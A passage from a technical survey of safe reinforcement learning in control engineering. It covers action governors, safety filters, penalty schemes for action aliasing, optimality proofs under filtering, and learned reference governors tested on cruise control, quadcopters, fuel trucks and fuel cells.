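It did so by *Q-learning*. The agent estimates a number Q(x, u) for each state x and action u. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes u now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with rewards counting less the later they come. Once the estimates are accurate, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q. With a governor in place, each time step runs as follows:

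1. The agent proposes an action uₚ. Usually this is the one with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it is a random one.
2. The governor leaves uₚ alone if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe action. Call the result u.
3. The plant carries out u.
4. The agent observes the next state x′ and the reward r(x, u).
5. The agent updates its estimate for the action it proposed:

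Q(x, uₚ) ← (1 − α) Q(x, uₚ) + α [r(x, u) + γ maxᵤ′ Q(x′, u′)].

The constant α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. States and actions are continuous, so a neural network stores the estimates, and the agent retrains it after each batch of runs. Each run starts in the safe set, as the governor's guarantee requires. Any other learning algorithm could replace Q-learning, because the governor's only input from the agent is the proposed action.

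### Which action gets the credit?

In step 5, the agent attributes the corrected action's reward to the action it proposed. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the state was 0.5, the agent proposed 0.4 and the governor applied −0.4. The agent records that 0.4 led to the reward and next state that −0.4 produced.

The 2021 design and its 2022 successor both use this rule, so that the correction is hidden from the agent and the agent can explore every action. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the agent stored −0.4 instead, it would never collect data on the actions above −0.4 in this state. If its estimate of the value of 0.4 started too high, the estimate would stay too high, and the agent would keep proposing 0.4.

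The drawback is that the agent cannot tell unsafe proposals apart, because every proposal from −0.4 to 1 leads to the same action and so the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The reward does not favor the safe −0.4 over the unsafe 0.4, so the agent may finish training with a policy that still needs constant correction.

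Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, still credit the proposed action, but subtract a penalty from its reward:

r(x, u) − M‖uₚ − u‖,

where M is a large constant. With M = 10, proposing 0.4 in the example costs 8 points, proposing −0.3 costs 1, and proposing −0.4 or anything below it costs nothing. The agent therefore learns that 0.4 is unsafe and also in which direction the safe actions lie. The fixed penalty in the suspension study carried only the first piece of information.

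In principle, the penalty does not change what the best behavior is, as long as the agent can propose any action the governor would apply. Proposing that action directly gives the same result without the penalty. In the 2021 design, the agent chose from a grid of actions while the governor could apply any value in between, so with a penalty the agent would sometimes have had to choose between being penalized and settling for a different action.

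A penalty for violations cannot replace the governor. Fang and colleagues point out that a penalized agent may still commit violations after training, either because its estimates contain errors or because the expected reward outweighs a small chance of a violation.

Fang and colleagues did not test their version of Q-learning in simulation. The evidence for proportional penalties comes from other filters. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which agents trained with proportional penalties often outperformed agents trained with constant penalties or none, and a 2025 study that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

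### Car following and soft landing

The 2021 simulation modeled adaptive cruise control. The state variables were the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the follower's speed. Every half second, the agent set the follower's acceleration between -3 and 3 m/s². The headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed) had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds, and the reward fell with the square of its distance from a 1.5-second target. The governor treated the lead car's acceleration as a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

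Over 20 training runs, the agent behind the governor never broke the headway limits. It also learned faster than an unfiltered agent, and its rewards varied less. The unfiltered agent broke the limits often at first and occasionally even after training, although by then it followed the lead car about as well as the governed agent.

The comparison favors the governor for two reasons. Both agents started from a policy that aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, which is outside the limits, so the unfiltered agent was bound to violate them early on. The reward also had no separate penalty for violations.

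The unfiltered agent did have such a penalty in the 2022 simulation by Yutong Li and colleagues, which used the soft landing described in the previous section. The system's two state variables are the position and speed of the mass. For the training runs, the researchers changed the mass to 1.3 kg and moved the wall to 5.5 m from the 5 m for which the policy had been designed. The agent had to adapt while the system was running.

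In 20 training runs, the unfiltered agent broke the limits less and less often, but it still sometimes broke them after training. The agent behind the governor never did. The governor's model allowed for any mass from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, which included the new mass, but not for uncertainty about the wall's position. The governor has to know that position because the speed limit depends on it.

The theory predicts zero violations as long as disturbances stay within their bounds, and in these simulations they did. For cruise control, the bound on the lead car's acceleration came from the same standard driving cycle that supplied its speeds during training. The runs do show that the approximate safe sets were good enough in practice, even though the cruise-control governor stopped the recursion after only 10 rounds. But they give little evidence about what happens when a real driver brakes harder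 than the designer expected.

Both studies used only simulations of small systems. The only other learner they trained was an unfiltered one, so they do not show whether an action governor is better for learning than, say, a barrier-function filter. Both also tested the trained policy with the governor on, so the results do not show how much of the safety the agent itself had learned.

### Does filtering make the learned policy worse?

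Some researchers have argued that a filter interferes with learning. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that when the best action is unsafe, the safe action closest to it may not be the best safe choice.

Suppose a robot drives on two wheels with speeds u₁ and u₂, and the cost of an action is

(u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − u₁)².

The first term penalizes deviation from a speed of 1, and the second penalizes deviation from a straight path. The best action is (1, 1), which has a cost of zero. If the left wheel may not exceed 0.5, the closest safe action is (0.5, 1). It slows only the left wheel, so the robot veers, and the cost is 0.5. Slowing both wheels to (0.5, 0.5) has a lower cost of 0.25.

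For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and choosing the safe action with the best Q-value. This gives the optimal safe policy if the Q estimates are correct for safe actions. The updates must use the same restriction, so the maximum in step 5 would be taken over safe actions only.

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly by computing how a small change in its parameters would affect performance. Gros and colleagues showed that this calculation has to account for the filter. When a constraint is active, a small change in the proposed action may not change the applied one. In the one-dimensional example, moving the proposal from 0.4 to 0.39 still results in an applied action of −0.4, so the corrected calculation gives the agent no information about how to improve in that state.

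Markgraf and colleagues compared this approach, which treats the filter as part of the policy, with the one used for action governors, which treats it as part of the environment. They proved that both approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties that approach could match or outperform the other.

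*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The filter φ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and passes every safe action unchanged. As in the 2021 and 2022 governor papers, the agent receives the reward for the action that φ applies.

The proof compares two ways of computing the value V of a state. An agent behind the filter can propose any action a, and the best it can achieve is

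maxₐ [r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E V(x′)],

where E V(x′) is the expected value of the next state. An agent that knows the constraints would maximize r(x, a) + γ E V(x′) over the safe actions only. But as a runs through all actions, φ(x, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are equal. Because γ is less than 1, only one function V satisfies the resulting equation. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value, and a policy that is optimal behind the filter is also the best safe policy, provided it keeps running behind the filter.

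This is compatible with the example of the two wheels, where the robot chose its action without regard to the filter, which then changed it. An agent that trains behind the filter learns to propose (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), because the penalty is 0.25 rather than 0.5. Gros and colleagues limited their warning to policies learned as if the projection did not exist.

The theorem has several assumptions:

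- The filter must allow every action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set. An action governor with the exact safe set does this. One whose safe set comes from a backup policy may not, and the same argument then shows only that the agent can find the best policy its filter permits.
- Training must start inside the safe set, and the system, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. This excludes a machine that keeps wearing out while the agent adapts to it.
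- The learning algorithm must converge. Proofs of this exist for Q-learning with a table of values, but the governor studies used neural networks.

The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. Aliasing can still slow learning, which is a reason to add a penalty even though the optimum does not require one.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, with 72 observed quantities, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal between pillars. In another, with 40, it had to circle quickly inside a wall. Both problems are far larger than those in the governor studies and too large for computing an exact safe set, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe, along with a fallback policy.

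One filter relied only on the network's estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered learning methods. The other filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot could stop without a collision. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Agents trained with either filter ended with returns at least as high as those from the unfiltered methods. On the circling task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final return.

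The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy. The experiments support the theorem's conclusion, but they don't exactly meet its assumptions because the filters were approximations.

The policy still depends on the filter. The proof requires the same filter after training, and the suspension agent with the best return shows that an agent can act unsafely without one, even if it was penalized for unsafe proposals.

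### Choosing among certified controllers

Another option is to give the agent only safe choices. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), Tsai, Zahed and colleagues let an agent choose from a fixed list of feedback controllers, each designed to keep a quadcopter within its safe set. The agent explores by trying different controllers, and no filter has to correct it while it runs.

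Tsai and colleagues tested four policies, including one that picked controllers at random, in a simulation with 14 state variables where the quadcopter had to fly to a point and hover there. They ran each policy 40 times, and none of the flights ended unsafely. The trained policy performed better than random choice, with an average return of −1,873 compared with −2,353, and switched controllers about 27 times per flight instead of 987.

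The agent can only do as well as the controllers on its list allow, whereas an action governor permits any safe action. The safety proof also has a gap, because it gives each controller its own Lyapunov function and therefore its own invariant set. Switching between controllers can take the system out of a set even if each controller, running alone from its own starting region, would keep the system inside it. To guarantee safety under any sequence of choices, the designer would need a single set that is invariant under every controller on the list.

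## What if the model is poor or computing time is short?

A governor's guarantee depends on a model whose errors stay within known bounds and a computer fast enough to solve the governor's problem before the next action is due. Many real systems lack such a model or such a computer.

### Treating unknown dynamics as a disturbance

If designers don't know part of a system's dynamics but can say how large its effect could be, they can treat it as a bounded disturbance, as the cruise-control governor did with the lead car's acceleration.

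A disturbance bound that is too wide shrinks the safe set. In the one-dimensional example, where the state doubles at every step, a bound of w̄ gives the safe interval |x| ≤ 1 − w̄. A bound of 0.2 gives the limit of 0.8 found earlier, and a bound of 0.4 lowers the limit to 0.6. Above 0.5 there is no safe set, because the disturbance can push even a state of zero too far for the strongest correction to stop the deviation from growing. Choosing too narrow a bound is worse, because the guarantee then no longer applies.

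In the early-2026 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues give an example in which the bound is certain:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t),  x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t) + sin(10x₁(t)).

The sine term always stays between −1 and 1, so a linear model with a disturbance of at most 1 covers it completely. The action can range from −6 to 6, so canceling the worst disturbance takes a sixth of the available force. The usual linear approximation, 10x₁, is accurate only near the origin, because the sine term changes sign about every 0.3 units of position. At x₁ = 1, the approximation gives 10 instead of −0.54.

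The action governor therefore keeps its full guarantee, but the controller still performs poorly. A conventional linear controller left the state oscillating around its target, with or without the governor. Fang and colleagues improved it by learning a *Koopman model*, which describes a nonlinear system with linear equations in a longer list of variables. Here the list was

x₁, x₂, sin(10x₁) and sin(10x₁ + 10x₂).

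The added variables make most of the system exactly linear. The next x₂ is the sum of x₂, u and the third variable. The next value of the third variable is the current value of the fourth, because the next x₁ is x₁ + x₂. Only the next value of the fourth variable has to be approximated, at least while the governor doesn't change the actions.

Learning started from a model that ignored the sine. At each step, the controller used the current model to propose an action without considering the constraints. The governor corrected the action if necessary, and a least-squares update adjusted the model to the observed result. In simulation, the average cost fell and leveled off, the system violated no constraints, and the state ended much closer to the target than under the original controller.

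The governor kept using the linear model with its fixed bound, so safety did not depend on the Koopman model, and learning did not enlarge the safe set. The example also makes learning easier than usual, because Fang and colleagues included the unknown sine term itself in the list of variables.

### Learning how far the output can swing

For some systems there is no usable model to put a bound around. Fuel sloshing in a partly filled tanker can tip the truck over, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning Reference Governor*, note that no accurate sloshing model is available for use while driving. Their *learning reference governor* doesn't try to learn the dynamics. It estimates a single function from data:

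D(v, δv, δx) is the farthest the output ever gets from its steady value for v when the state starts δx away from the resting point for v and the reference changes from v to v + δv.

Let d(v) be the distance from that steady output to the nearest limit. If D(v, δv, δx) ≤ d(v), the output cannot cross the limit, so the change δv is safe. The test is conservative because it treats a swing away from the limit like a swing towards it.

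The method needs less prior knowledge than a full model, but still a fair amount:

- For every constant reference, the closed-loop system must settle at a single resting point from any starting state. The theory includes no unknown disturbances.
- The designer must know the resting state and steady output for each reference, for example from experiments in which the system is left to settle.
- The designer must know a constant L that limits how fast D can change. In the simplest version, D differs by at most L times the distance between two points (v, δv, δx).
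- The designer must know an observation time T long enough that the largest swing seen within it, plus a small margin ε, is at least D.

With this knowledge, every measurement gives an upper bound on D at any other point, equal to the measured value plus ε plus L times the distance between the two points. The governor uses the lowest of these bounds. Before it has any data, it relies on D being zero when the system is at rest and the reference does not change.

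Suppose the system is at rest, the nearest limit is 1 away and L = 0.5. The first change in the reference can be at most 1/0.5 = 2. If the measured swing plus ε is only 0.3, that leaves 0.7 to spare. The next time the system rests at the same point, the governor can allow a change of 2 + 0.7/0.5 = 3.4.

As in other reference governors, keeping the previous reference is always safe, so constraints hold from the first step and training can stop at any time. More data only make the governor less conservative. An earlier version from 2019 learned from constraint violations and eliminated them gradually, which would be unacceptable for a truck.

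### Keeping a fuel truck upright

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a truck driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 2,000 kg of fuel in a half-full tank. The reference was the steering-wheel angle. The constraint limited the load transfer ratio, the difference between the loads on the right and left tires divided by the truck's weight. If the ratio rises above 1 or falls below −1, the wheels on one side may leave the ground.

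During training, the steering command switched between 50 degrees left and right every 20 seconds. At first the governor let through almost no steering. As data accumulated, it followed the command more closely, and the load transfer ratio reached its limit but never exceeded it. After training, the truck also stayed within the limit in a standard abrupt-steering test that it failed without the governor.

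Because speed and fill level can change, D. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that takes both as extra inputs. It kept the truck within the limit during braking from 30 to 20 m/s and acceleration from 20 to 30 m/s. It had no data on sharp turns with a nearly full tank at 30 m/s, and it remained very conservative under those conditions.

The value of L is the weak point. Liu and colleagues estimated from 80 sampled points that L had to be above 0.28, and they ran the method with 0.3 and 0.5. The slope may be steeper somewhere they didn't sample, and if L is too small, the proof fails. A larger L is safer but slows learning. On a real truck, engineers would also have to collect the samples without rolling the truck over.

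The data set grows with training, and the governor has to check every point in it. Liu and colleagues show that the governor can keep just one point from each small region of the data. This raises the estimate of D by a limited amount but never lowers it below the true value, so the guarantee still holds. Storing the estimate in a neural network, as they did in a companion study, may lose the strict guarantee, because the network can underestimate D.

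### Why action governors can be slow

The action governor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* took about 30 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer in 2021, which was fast enough for a cruise controller that acted every 500 milliseconds. But that time was an average rather than a worst case, the system had just three state variables, and a car's onboard computer is usually slower than a desktop. Training with the governor took around 130 seconds per episode, longer than without it. The researchers left the method's scalability for future work.

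Two computations grow quickly. The first is computing the safe set, which the designer does in advance. For a piecewise affine model with non-convex constraints, this set consists of many convex pieces. In each round of the recursion, for each region of the model and each piece of the current set, the algorithm computes the states from which some action leads into that piece. Each of these computations can produce several new pieces and requires projecting a shape from the combined space of states and actions onto the states, which can take a lot of computation as the number of variables grows.

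The second is the mixed-integer program that the governor solves at every step. In the 2021 formulation, the solver has to choose, for each forbidden piece, one face that the next state must lie beyond. With ten rectangular pieces, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. A good solver rules out most of them without trying them, but the time this takes is hard to predict. In the 2022 design by Li and colleagues, the solver only has to choose one convex piece of the safe set, though it may take many pieces to cover the space around many obstacles.

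If the constraints are convex and the model is linear, the generalized action governor avoids both problems and keeps its guarantee. Otherwise, designers may have to approximate.

### Imitating the governor with a neural network

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the solver with a neural network. They recorded the safe action that a trained policy and its governor chose in each state, then trained the network to reproduce those actions. The network then controlled the system alone. In 500 soft-landing simulations with random starting states and disturbances, this cut computing time by more than 95 percent on average. Replacing the solver also avoids the difficulty of certifying optimization software for a safety-critical machine.

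The safety guarantee no longer holds with the network. Training makes the network's error small on average, but even a small error matters near the edge of the safe set. In the one-dimensional example, the only safe action at x = 0.8 is −1. If a network outputs −0.95 instead, the next state can reach 0.85, from which no sequence of actions is certain to keep the system within its limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur, and suggest the method for applications that can tolerate slight ones.

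### Correcting the network's output

A safer approach is to use the network's output as a first guess and then correct it. *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2024) does this for a car's fuel cell. The reference is the electric current drawn from the cell. If it rises too fast, the cell runs short of oxygen, and if it falls too fast, the airflow through the compressor can break down.

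Their starting point was a simulation-based governor like Bemporad's. Each simulation covered 5 seconds, and the governor tried up to 15 candidate references per step. They trained a network to imitate this governor, then added a correction that needs only one simulation:

1. The network suggests a reference vₙ.
2. The governor simulates the system with vₙ held constant, which gives the predicted output ŷₙ(j) at each future step j. The constraint is that the output must not exceed zero.
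3. It also computes the sensitivity S(j), the rate at which the output at step j changes with the reference.
4. It moves the reference as far towards the desired value as it can while satisfying, for every j,

ŷₙ(j) + S(j)(v − vₙ) + (M/2)(v − vₙ)² ≤ 0.

The first two terms use a straight line to estimate the output for a different reference v. The third allows for the error in this estimate, where M is a bound on how sharply the true relationship can curve. Suppose the network suggests 100 amperes, the predicted output is 0.02 too high, S is 0.01 per ampere and M is 0.0002. The straight line alone would require a reduction of 2 amperes, and the error term increases this to 2.04. The further v is from the network's suggestion, the larger the allowance, so a poor network makes the governor more cautious. If no reference passes, the governor keeps the previous one.

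Ayubirad and Ossareh timed three versions on a laptop in a simulated drive. The controller ran every 10 milliseconds.

| Governor | Average time | Worst case | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated simulation | 7.68 ms | 22.9 ms | Yes |
| Network alone | 1.82 ms | 3.1 ms | No |
| Network with correction | 4.19 ms | 5.8 ms | Yes |

Only the corrected network was both safe and fast enough. It had two neurons in its hidden layer and was trained on 1,000 data points, while the uncorrected one had ten and was trained on 16,200. A third network, trained on 500 points, also satisfied the constraints after correction, but the current followed sudden drops in demand poorly.

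Ayubirad and Ossareh prove that the corrected governor always satisfies the constraints if the model is exact, the starting reference is safe and M is a true bound. Such an M is laborious to calculate and can make the governor too cautious, so in the tests they adjusted M by trial and error until it was just enough to prevent violations. For the oxygen constraint, the resulting values were negative. The M in the proof bounds an absolute value and cannot be negative, so the proof does not cover the governor they tested.

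The governor was also tested on a more detailed fuel-cell model, with nine state variables instead of three, added sensor noise, and changes in temperature and humidity. The ratio of supplied to consumed oxygen fell 0.1, or about 5 percent, below its required minimum of 1.9. The governor based on repeated simulation did almost the same, so the violation came from the governor's model rather than from the network. Preventing it would require a governor that plans for the worst case across a range of models.

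*A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2025) extends the approach to a governor that plans a whole sequence of references instead of holding one constant. This gives the governor more freedom but normally requires solving a nonlinear program with many unknowns at every step. Here, the network generates the full sequence, and a correction step adjusts it using the sensitivity of each future output to each planned reference. The correction only requires solving a quadratic program, which is much easier. On the fuel cell, a well-trained version performed almost identically to the original governor and was 23 times faster in the worst case.

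This governor offers a weaker guarantee even before the network is added. It checks the constraints only over a finite horizon, and it may break them at a high penalty when it finds no other solution, so that it doesn't get stuck on an old reference. Ayubirad and Ossareh note that extra conditions on the final predicted state could extend the guarantee to all future time, and that the correction would preserve it, but did not develop this version.
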